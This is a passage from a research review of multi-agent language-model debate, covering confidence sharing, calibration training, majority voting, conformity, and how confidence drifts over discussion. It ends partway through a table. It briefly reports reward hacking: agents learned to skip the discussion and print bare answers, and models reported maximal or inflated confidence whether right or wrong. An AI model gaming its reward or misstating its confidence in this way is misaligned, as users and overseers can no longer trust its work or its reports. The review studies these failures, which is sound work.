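Zhu and colleagues took the idea from research on people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of volunteers two brief displays of striped patches. One display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person had to choose that display. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

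The researchers measured each person's sensitivity $s$, which is higher for someone who can detect smaller differences in contrast. They then compared four models of what partners communicate. The one that fitted best assumes that partners share only their confidence, and predicts a joint sensitivity of

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This formula follows if each person reports the strength of the signal relative to the noise in their own perception. Adding two such reports sums their signals but increases the independent noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one of them instead has a sensitivity of 0.3, that person's report adds just as much noise but much less signal, and the pair reaches only 0.92. A pair should therefore do worse than its better member whenever one partner's sensitivity is less than about 41%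 of the other's.

Four experiments tested this:

- Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better members.
- In 11 other pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display on some trials. The pairs gained nothing on average in that condition, and most pairs below the 41% ratio did worse than the better partner.
- Fourteen pairs could share their choices but not discuss them. They gained nothing, even though they learned after every trial who had been right.
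- Eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still gained.

The third and fourth results are good evidence that confidence on each trial mattered, not just knowing which partner was usually better. They also suggest that a group mixing strong and weak language models could lose accuracy if both kinds use the confidence scale in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' theorem doesn't address this case because it covers only identical agents. People don't reliably use the scale differently either. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, partners' ratings tend to move towards each other over repeated trials.

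Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the benefit without any conversation. He had 38 people do the same contrast task alone, then paired them for the analysis and took the answer of whichever partner was more confident on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner in each pair.

He then turned to questions that most people get wrong. In two tasks, people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and Koriat deliberately included misleading pairs. On the items that most people got right, following the more confident partner raised accuracy from the better partner's 82.5% to 85.9%. On the items that most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 19.9%, and the *less* confident partner was right 31.9% of the time. Koriat argues that people draw on a shared stock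 of cues and feel confident when most of the cues they sample support the same answer, so their confidence tracks the answer that other people would give.

Copies of one language model have much more in common with each other than people do. If their confidence works like this, the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' assumption holds on the questions where a majority vote fails, and a group that weights answers by confidence will get those questions wrong more often.

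### Language models that share their confidence

*ReConcile* was an early use of confidence in multi-agent debate. In the 2023 paper, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed questions for up to three rounds. The prompts included the models' confidence scores, and a confidence-weighted vote decided the final answer. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of commonsense reasoning, the vote's accuracy rose from 74.3% on the first answers to 79.0% after two rounds.

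Confidence contributed little of this. When the researchers removed confidence from both the discussion and the vote, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7%, a difference of one or two questions. Removing the examples of explanations that had corrected each model's past mistakes lowered accuracy to 74.5%. Replacing the three models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy to 72.2%, although that change also removed the two models that had scored higher than ChatGPT alone.

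*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, published in September 2025, gives a clearer test. It starts from the finding that when only one of two models was right at first, fewer than half of plain debates ended with both giving the right answer. In the paper's system, ConfMAD, GPT-4o mini debates either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Both models answer alone and then take turns for two rounds, seeing each other's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. If they still disagree, the more confident model's answer becomes the final one.

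The score is either a number that the model states or the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, adjusted for length. The researchers also converted raw scores using two methods fitted on separate questions. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to the chance of being right. Histogram binning sorts scores into bands and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its band. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks: two of mathematics, one of general knowledge (MMLU), and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

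| Confidence shared | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Stated, raw | 73.3% | 77.0% |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| Stated, histogram binning | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| From probabilities, raw | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| From probabilities, Platt scaling | 73.5% | 78.6% |
| From probabilities, histogram binning | 72.9% | 77.2% |

Raw confidence gave most of the benefit, between 1.7 and 2.6 points. Platt scaling added another 1.0 to 2.2 points. Histogram binning made stated confidence less useful than raw confidence.

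Part of the gain may come from settling disagreements. With two agents, every disagreement is a tie, which the version without confidence breaks at random. But tie-breaking can't account for all of the gain, because the agents' own final answers improved too. With Platt-scaled probabilities, each model's average accuracy at the end of the debate was 1.6 to 3.9 points higher than without confidence.

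ConfMAD also provides some evidence on a key assumption of the rising-belief theorem, that confidence favours the right agent *within* a question. It examined cases in which one agent was right, the other was wrong and their confidence scores differed. In the first answers of GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, the right agent was the more confident in 60.8% of these cases with raw probabilities, 66.8% with Platt scaling and 68.3% with temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on the most likely words. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figure was 61.4% with Platt scaling but only 55.2% with histogram binning. All these rates are above 50%, so the assumption held on average for first answers, but the rates fell in every setting after one round of discussion.

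Even at the best rate, the more confident agent was wrong in nearly a third of these disagreements. The two agents are also different models, so their scores can reflect which model is stronger at a subject, information that scores from five copies of one model would lack.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues work with copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, and try to make the assumption true by training. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning to attach a confidence $w$ to its answer, with a reward proportional to

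$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like Fan and colleagues' reward, this one encourages calibrated confidence. Training failed to settle on a random mix of questions, because the models were right so often that they learned to report 10 out of 10 every time. It worked on harder questions, which the models got right about half the time.

On a set of hard questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.7 to 15.3 points for Qwen and from 25.7 to 16.7 for Llama. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 57.6% to 75.4% for Qwen and from 64.4% to 76.3% for Llama. (Both figures compare answers to different questions, so they don't test the theorem's assumption directly.)

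A second stage trained the agents to revise after reading other agents' answers and confidence scores. The reward combined correctness with calibration. The agents soon found a shortcut: ignoring the discussion and printing only a final answer. To stop this, the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", scaled at half the reward for a right answer. The training therefore directly rewarded some of the visible engagement in these debates.

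Five agents then debated for five rounds on six benchmarks. The agents had trained on questions from four of them (GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and MMLU), but not on the science questions in the other two, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. The varied start in the table is a separate change to the first answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
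| Vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with a varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied start, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate with trained confidence beat the vote by 1.3 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. Most of the gain came from the two benchmarks outside the training set, where it averaged 2.3 points with Qwen and 5.6 with Llama. On the four training benchmarks it averaged less than a point. This is encouraging, because agents that had only memorised something about the training benchmarks would have gained more on those than on the other two.

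The confidence reward itself accounts for less of the improvement. When both groups had a varied start, agents trained with the reward scored 2.0 points higher than agents trained without it for Qwen, and 0.9 points higher for Llama. Without the varied start, Llama agents trained with the reward scored lower than those trained without it on GSM8K (88.2% against 89.1%) and CommonsenseQA (73.4% against 74.7%), although Zhu and colleagues describe the reward as better on every dataset.

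The vote in the table is also a weak baseline, because it counts five answers from untrained models, while the trained agents write 25 responses. A fairer baseline would weight the trained agents' first answers by their confidence, with no discussion afterward. In the counts model, that beats a round of discussion. Without this comparison, the results show that training agents to use confidence improves debate, but not that exchanging confidence is better than adding it up.

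An example in Zhu and colleagues' paper casts doubt on whether the agents follow the weighted-counts rule. The question asks which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two agents choose waning crescent, with confidences of 2 and 3 out of 10. Two choose full moon, each at 3, and one chooses third quarter, the right answer, at 2. Third quarter has the least weight behind it, yet one of the full-moon agents switches to it and raises its confidence from 3 to 8, describing the reasoning of the agent that chose third quarter as particularly strong. That reasoning had more influence than the confidence stated with it, which fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that these models respond to arguments.

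### Starting from more varied answers

No weighting can help if none of the first answers is right. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw ten answers instead of five and pick five that include as many distinct answers as possible. This needs no training and increased the share of questions with at least one right answer in the starting group from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama.

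The average number of different answers rose much less, from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama. Together, Qwen's figures imply that about three-quarters of the extra answers were right, a surprisingly high share for answers that had not appeared in an ordinary sample of five. Raising the sampling temperature instead, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not help. At 1.2 rather than 1.0, Qwen gave slightly fewer different answers and was less accurate, and sometimes it just gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

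Picking for variety also discards information. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two contain different mistakes, the chosen five will include both mistakes, and the share of right answers will drop from 80% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that a varied start helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows. Their illustration uses the chance that at least one answer is right, but the agents must still recognise that answer.

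Starting with varied answers raised the accuracy of plain debate by 4.6 points with Qwen and 2.8 with Llama, but these debates were still less accurate than the vote in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding varied first answers to trained confidence improved accuracy by half a point with Qwen and not at all with Llama. In ordinary debates, variety among the first answers correlated only weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). Both correlations are statistically significant over 26,624 debates, but variety explains at most half a percent of the variance in the gain.

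### Letting unsure agents abstain

A group can give an unsure agent no weight at all, rather than just less. This approach starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states for an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If all voters are equally likely to be right, are right more often than not, and vote independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

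Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends the theorem to agents that can decline to vote. Agent $i$ has a fixed chance $p_i$ of getting a task right, which it doesn't know. It practises on $T-1$ tasks and learns after each whether it was right. Its confidence is the probability, given this record, that $p_i$ is above one half. An agent that begins with no opinion and gets three tasks right and two wrong is about 66% confident. On the final task, it votes only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. If $v_i$ is the chance that agent $i$ votes, the majority is right with probability at least

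$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_i (2p_i - 1)\,v_i\right)^2}{2\sum_i \left((T-1)(2p_i-1)^2 + 4\right)}\right)$$

Karge also proves that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that average accuracy stays above one half by some fixed margin and every competent agent keeps at least a fixed chance of voting.

In Karge's simulations, half the agents are right 75% of the time and half are right 35% of the time. After 19 practice tasks and with a threshold of 0.5, about 99% of the strong agents vote but only 9% of the weak ones do, so the voters' average accuracy rises from 55% to 72%. With 50 agents, letting agents abstain raises the chance that the majority is right from about 73% to 99%. The formula guarantees only 17%, because it allows for the worst case. A very high threshold does harm because even strong agents rarely qualify to vote.

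"Confidence" here is an agent's track record over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent is unsure about the current question. The agents also never talk to one another, and the theorem requires their answers to be independent conditional on the right answer. Karge ran no language models and leaves dependent answers for later work.

When voters' errors are dependent, even a very large group is not certain to reach the right answer. Suppose the strong agents are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but share a misconception that lowers this to 30% on the rest. Each still averages 75% and qualifies to vote, but in a very large group the majority is right on the first set of questions and wrong on the second. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as a group grows, the majority's error rate levels off at the probability of a situation that makes most voters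 wrong together. If the correlation between voters is $\gamma$, a group of any size is equivalent to at most $1/\gamma$ independent voters, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Language models can be much more alike than that. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three calls to language models voted on trading signals. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have produced a right majority 64.9% of the time. The correlation was 0.96, which made the three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Abstention based on past accuracy would not have helped much, because voters this similar have nearly the same record and would vote or abstain together.

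*Remember and Reweight* (2026) uses track records in the debate itself. Each agent looks up similar past debates and checks how often each peer was right in them. It marks a peer's response as high-confidence only if that peer's record is good enough, regardless of the confidence the peer would have stated. This can reduce the influence of several agents that share a misconception, but only if the misconception has already led them to wrong answers in similar debates.

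## The view that deliberation spreads errors

In the counting model, a round of discussion lowers the accuracy of a five-agent vote by less than two percentage points. Some groups of real models lose far more accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of Ministral-3-8B solve word problems from GSM-Hard. A vote on their first answers was right 27.7% of the time. After the copies spent two rounds reading one another's solutions, the vote was right 20.7% of the time, below the 24.7% that one agent scored alone. Copies that revised their own answers twice without reading anyone else's reached 48.3%.

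On 100 of the 300 attempts, revising alone gave the right answer and debate gave a wrong one. At least one debater had started with the right answer in 96 of those cases, and a majority had in 56. A majority vote before the debate would have got those 56 right. This is about the strongest evidence there is that discussion can make a group's answers worse.

The full experiment covered three models and two benchmarks. One benchmark, "MMLU-Hard", consists of five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. Ten agents answered and then revised their answers twice. In a third condition, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without giving them anything relevant to copy.

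| Benchmark and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
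| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate came out behind solo revision in every row, though chance could explain both of Llama's gaps. Only Ministral on GSM-Hard shows a collapse.

Two details of the set-up make debate look worse, or revision look better, than they might elsewhere. Each agent saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so the debaters judged truncated arguments. The first prompt also asked for no more than four lines, and one Qwen2.5-7B agent scored only 25.6% on GSM-Hard, compared with 53.6% for the same model giving one direct answer in M3MAD-Bench. Much of the later improvement may just be recovery from this low initial score.

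### Four ways to fail

For M3MAD-Bench, published in January 2026, Li and colleagues read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

- Incorrect conformity: an agent with the right answer gives in to a wrong consensus.
- Collective delusion: the agents reinforce one another's false assumptions.
- Context degradation: the exchange gets worse over the rounds, as agents repeat themselves or drift from the required format.
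- Selection failure: the right answer comes up in the discussion, but the final rule doesn't choose it.

Collective delusion accounted for 65 of the failures and selection failure for 17. The other two kinds together accounted for 18, so the familiar case of a correct agent giving in to the group was fairly rare here.

These counts don't show how many of the failures the discussion caused. If all the agents believe a false premise before the first message, they will probably get the question wrong without talking, too. A transcript of them repeating the premise to each other doesn't show whether any of them would have dropped it without the discussion. The sample also leaves out every debate that corrected an error. In the same benchmark, plain debate scored slightly higher than a five-sample vote with most models, so debate can fail in many cases and still improve accuracy slightly overall.

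The design of the debate matters a great deal, though. M3MAD-Bench includes an adversarial method in which one agent has to challenge the other for three rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method averaged 38.2% accuracy over seven sets of questions, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, it cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.0% to 40.6%. Compulsory disagreement seems to lead weak models to abandon right answers.

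### Giving in to other agents

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, asked small models to judge whether a solution was right, given the reference answer. In one set-up, three copies of Qwen3-4B running at different temperatures gave their verdicts, then criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds. When the first verdicts differed, incorrect reasoning from peers swayed a correct agent in 35 to 40% of cases.

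Despite that rate, the group was right 87.04% of the time, only 0.77 points less than one Qwen3-4B agent working alone. This is partly because three agents giving yes-or-no verdicts can only disagree two to one. If the lone agent is correct, the majority is already wrong, so the group's verdict is wrong whether or not that agent gives in. The rate also leaves out how often discussion corrected a wrong agent, which Laddha and colleagues don't report.

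All seven groups that Laddha and colleagues ran with the standard response limit scored 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than their strongest member did alone. A group that combined Qwen3-4B with two weaker models lost the most. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives agents little else to discuss, so a confident error passes easily from one agent to another.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report a much higher rate of conformity, up to 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, but this probably doesn't measure how often agents gave in to their peers. In their supplementary tables, the rate counts every agent whose answer matches the most common answer among its peers, including agents that held that answer all along. If the 85.5% was calculated the same way, most of that agreement existed before the debate, because on average 87.2% of the agents already shared the most common first answer.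 There was more movement toward the majority on GSM-Hard, where 58.4% shared the most common answer at first and the conformity rate after debate was 73.4%.

When an agent gives in, the group loses dissent that a later check could have used, even if its answer doesn't change. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate erased almost all disagreement, and that by round 3 every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one vote with a vote from a verification step corrected errors before the debate but had no effect afterwards. Changing one vote can't overturn a unanimous decision the way it can a three-to-two split.

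### Why similar agents settle on the first majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a theory of how this happens. Like Hu and colleagues' theorem in favour of debate, it has agents choose between "concepts" $\theta$, or ways of understanding the question. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives their central formula, which in the notation used here is

$$P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{1,t-1}, \dots, y_{n,t-1}) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(y_{i,t} \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_{j,t-1} \mid \theta)$$

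The factors before the product describe how agent $i$ would answer question $x$ alone. The product is the effect of the debate, in which each response multiplies the weight of the concepts it fits. Five responses from one shared habit therefore count five times, which is the double counting described earlier.

Suppose five identical agents consider one true concept and one false one, and the question alone gives odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the true one. An agent answers correctly 90% of the time under the true concept and 10% of the time under the false one, so 58% of first answers are right. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 9, and each wrong answer divides them by 9. If three of the five first answers are right, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, and each agent has an 84% chance of being right in the next round. If only two are right, the odds fall to 1 to 6 and the chance drops to 21%.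 The difference of one first answer decides which way the group moves, and the next round usually moves it further in the same direction.

Estornell and Liu conclude that when models or their responses are similar, debate converges to the majority opinion. This explains why a lone correct agent so rarely wins, but not why a group would do worse than a vote on the first answers, since settling on the initial majority gives the same result. A group does worse only if something overturns correct majorities. A strong shared leaning can do that within the same formula. If the question alone made the false concept 20 times as likely as the true one, three right answers out of five would still leave the odds at 20 to 9 in favour of the false one. But agents with that leaning would rarely start with a correct majority.

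*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a physical model of interacting particles to debate among language-model agents. The model predicts that the group abruptly converges on a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on how random their answers are. Mixing different kinds of agents makes the change more gradual.

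Mixed groups should help on either theory, and sometimes they do. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate, compared with 50.0% when the agents revised alone. Both scores were higher than any that either model reached in a group of its own kind. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same team scored 6.5 points lower after debate than after solo revision, and a team of Qwen and Llama agents did worse with debate on both benchmarks. Each of these results comes from a single run of 100 questions. In M3MAD-Bench, most mixed groups scored between the worst and best single-model groups. Models from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes, and a weaker model adds mistakes of its own.

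### Distraction and missed answers

Distraction, rather than the spread of errors, seems to explain most of Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard. Its accuracy was 48.3% when it revised alone, but reading unrelated solutions, which contained no relevant mistakes to copy, lowered it by 17.0 points to 31.3%. Reading real peer solutions lowered accuracy by another 10.6 points.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In the last round, those with a right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, but only 26.5% of all agents ended up with their peers' most common answer. They also agreed with one another less than agents that revised alone did. Their answers scattered, which is nearly the opposite of what the majority theory predicts. Qwen2.5-7B, however, did better with unrelated solutions than with relevant ones (63.2% to 58.8%), so the relevant solutions seem to have lowered its performance.

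Degradation of this kind can also be an artefact of the experimental settings. On MMLU-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited responses to 350 tokens, and by the last round of debate, 82.2% of Ministral's responses hit the limit before reaching an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased debate accuracy from 40.7% to 62.0% and cut its deficit against solo revision from 26.3 points to 3.3. Ferreira and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with long debates. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the 350-token limit for GSM-Hard, where almost all the answers were readable but the agents had little space to check nine other solutions.

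Selection failure occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the team's vote is wrong. After debate on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Some of this 32.3-point gap is luck rather than knowledge that the group failed to use. If ten agents guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but no voting rule could pick out the right answer better than chance. On MMLU-Hard, which has four options, the gap was larger for all three models when agents revised alone than when they debated. For Llama, it was 41.7 points after solo revision and 24.3 after debate.

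The gap is more informative on GSM-Hard, where the answers are large whole numbers and much harder to guess, but solo revision also left a gap of 18.7 points there. A better sign of damage is the share of problems on which at least one Ministral agent had the right answer, which debate reduced from 57.0% to 53.0% and solo revision raised to 67.0%.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five GPT-4o agents. The agents first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth. Each agent then reconsidered the disputed questions under three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer: alone, with its peers' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning.

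The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. More than half of the agents that switched after seeing answers had also switched when alone, though not always to the same answer. The table groups the changes by what was needed to produce them, and its last two rows count only switches to an answer that a peer had given.

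| What it took to change the answer | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Without the solo condition, many of the changes in the first row would have looked like social influence. Laddha and colleagues' rate of 35 to 40% has no such control, so some of those correct agents may simply have been unstable. Instability varies widely by model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its disputed answers when alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

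The table is also evidence against the idea that influence is mostly harmful. Peers' answers led to slightly more corrections than losses, even though about half of the agents that were wrong and didn't change their answer when alone had no correct peer to learn from. To make the comparison fair, Hao and colleagues looked only at wrong agents with at least one correct peer and adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. After seeing peers' answers, about 33% of those wrong agents moved to the right answer, while 24% of right agents moved to a wrong one.

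Among agents that changed their answers only after seeing an argument, slightly more switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A separate test used cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted one peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0% of the time when it saw a plausible wrong solution. With the same materials, the rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates would be lower in ordinary debates, but all three models adopted wrong answers more often when they came with a bad argument.

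For the group as a whole, the good and bad influence cancelled out. A vote on the agents' first answers was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. The vote was right on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and on the same share after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others, so the extra reading neither improved nor harmed the group's accuracy.

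Making agents more stubborn doesn't solve the problem. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to switch answers and prompted the top fifth to think independently. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy didn't detectably change.

### Agreement for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer without agreeing on why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain its effect by three mutually exclusive mechanisms. The recommendation is correct, but at least two of the explanations are wrong, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

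Wang and Yang tested how debate affects such cases by running three copies of Qwen2.5 72B for one round on about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks. They used software to compare the reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer. Contradictions between matching steps fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one benchmark and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. The similarity of the reasoning also fell slightly, from 0.80 on both benchmarks to 0.79 on one and 0.77 on the other, and accuracy barely changed. Wang and Yang interpret this as surface harmony, in which agents drop conflicting statements without adopting a common argument.

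The fall in contradictions depends on leaving out the questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate, about 15% of the total. If all of those counted as full contradictions, the rate would have risen. Real contradictions were rare among agents that agreed on an answer. In the 50 correct cases with the least similar reasoning, Wang and Yang found conflicting premises in two on one benchmark and one on the other. Most often the agents had used different but compatible arguments, which may be a good sign, since two independent arguments support an answer better than one. More worryingly, in 11 and 15 cases respectively, an agent adopted the majority's answer and gave no reasoning.

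Forcing agents to share their reasons didn't make them more accurate either. When prompts required every claim to name a supporting medical fact and every agent to take a position on the others' claims, the agents' reasoning became much more similar. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower on both benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the comparisons cost

None of these experiments compares debate with independent work at an equal number of tokens. Debate had the larger budget in nearly all of them, so its failure to do better is stronger evidence against it. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave both sides the same number of responses, but the debaters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens because they had so much to read. Hao and colleagues' full discussion used 57% more tokens than solo reconsideration and reached the same accuracy. Laddha and colleagues compared three agents over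 several rounds with a single agent. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and also found no consistent advantage over simpler single-agent methods, even with extra computation.

Debate can use far more tokens than a single agent and still score lower. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen2.5-7B agent allowed to write at length scored 66.7% using 619 tokens per question, while ten debating copies scored 60.7% using 17,401. On GSM-Hard, however, the single agent writing at length scored only 43.5%, compared with 58.8% for the debate.

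A newer model fared better with debate. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after debate, compared with 86.0% for a vote on their first answers and 87.0% after solo revision. However, the test had only 100 questions, and debate used about 1.6 times as many tokens as solo revision. On GSM-Hard, the same group's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.0% after debate.

In the two equal-budget comparisons mentioned earlier, from Zhao and colleagues and from a workshop study of fact-checking, debate did slightly better than a vote among independent samples. Comparisons with solo revision provide most of the evidence against debate in this section, but these experiments have not yet compared the two methods using the same number of tokens.

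## Does stated confidence still track correctness after agents have talked?

Weighting answers by confidence helps a group only if agents with the right answer tend to be more confident than agents with a wrong answer to the same question. In the ConfMAD experiments, this held for first answers, but less strongly after one round of discussion. A weighted vote is no better than a plain one if discussion removes the difference in confidence, and worse if discussion reverses it.

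Even well-calibrated confidence may not show which of two disagreeing agents is right, because calibration describes an average over many questions. Suppose agents get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and always report those percentages as their confidence. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74% of the time (counting ties as half). But two agents that disagree about the same question always report the same confidence, so it can't settle their disagreement. Agents that report 99% when right and 98% when wrong are badly calibrated, yet choosing the more confident one would correctly settle every disagreement between a right agent and a wrong one.

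AUROC, the measure used for UMAS, usually compares answers to different questions, so it can be high even when confidence doesn't indicate which agent in a group is right.

### Rising and falling confidence

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, published in May 2025, is the best-known evidence that talking inflates confidence. Models argued opposite sides and bet privately on their own victory. Only one side can win, so the bets should average 50%, but the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate. When models debated copies of themselves and were told they had a 50% chance of winning, the average bet still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

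A debater in a contest has to defend its side and predict who will win, not who is right. Agents solving a problem together can switch to a better answer, and all of them can be right at once. Their confidence should rise if discussion has corrected errors, but it is worrying if it rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that during joint deliberation, confidence rose by 10.49 points in runs that ended with a wrong answer, but only 5.54 points in runs that ended with the right one. This shrank the confidence gap between right and wrong runs by about five points, and wrong runs ended with confidence near 90%. Agents also became more confident after switching answers, even to a wrong one, although the rise was larger in runs that ended correctly.

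Debate can lower confidence without making it a better guide to correctness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate lowered the judges' average confidence by 3.3 to 4.7 points in all seven arrangements with several judges. AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 44% and 48% after deliberation in panels of similar judges, slightly worse than guessing. In diverse panels, confidence still separated them to some extent. Ordinary groups may not do as badly, because this experiment deliberately induced a belief in the judges. Answers that fitted the belief got 10.0 extra points of confidence, while correct answers got only 3.5.

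A third pattern is that discussion barely affects agents' confidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had agents check whether sources supported claims. Their confidence in round 2 correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in round 1 but only at 0.10 with being right. AUROC improved from 53.5% to 60.6%, but answers given with at least 90% confidence were still right only about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

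None of these three results shows what would have happened if the agents had reconsidered alone, so some of the changes in confidence may come from reconsidering rather than from talking.

### An audit of letting the most confident agent speak

Some systems let the most confident agent speak next. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, examined records of one such system working on 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took part. Each turn had three steps:

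1. Every agent privately filled in a form with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The system chose the agent with the highest confidence, taking the first one in a tie.
3. That agent wrote a public message, which the others could read. Nobody saw the private forms.

An evaluator that could see the reference answer also gave the agents hints between longer rounds, so they had help that an ordinary group would not have.

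The researchers asked whether confidence matched accuracy, whether the most confident agent was right, and whether that agent's public answer was the one it had given privately. They repeated the audit with multiple-choice biology questions and with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The table's last three columns give the share of turns in which the most confident agent, a random agent, or at least one agent had the right private answer.

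| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC | Most confident agent | Random agent | At least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | 51.8% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 49.7% | 49.0% | 54.9% |
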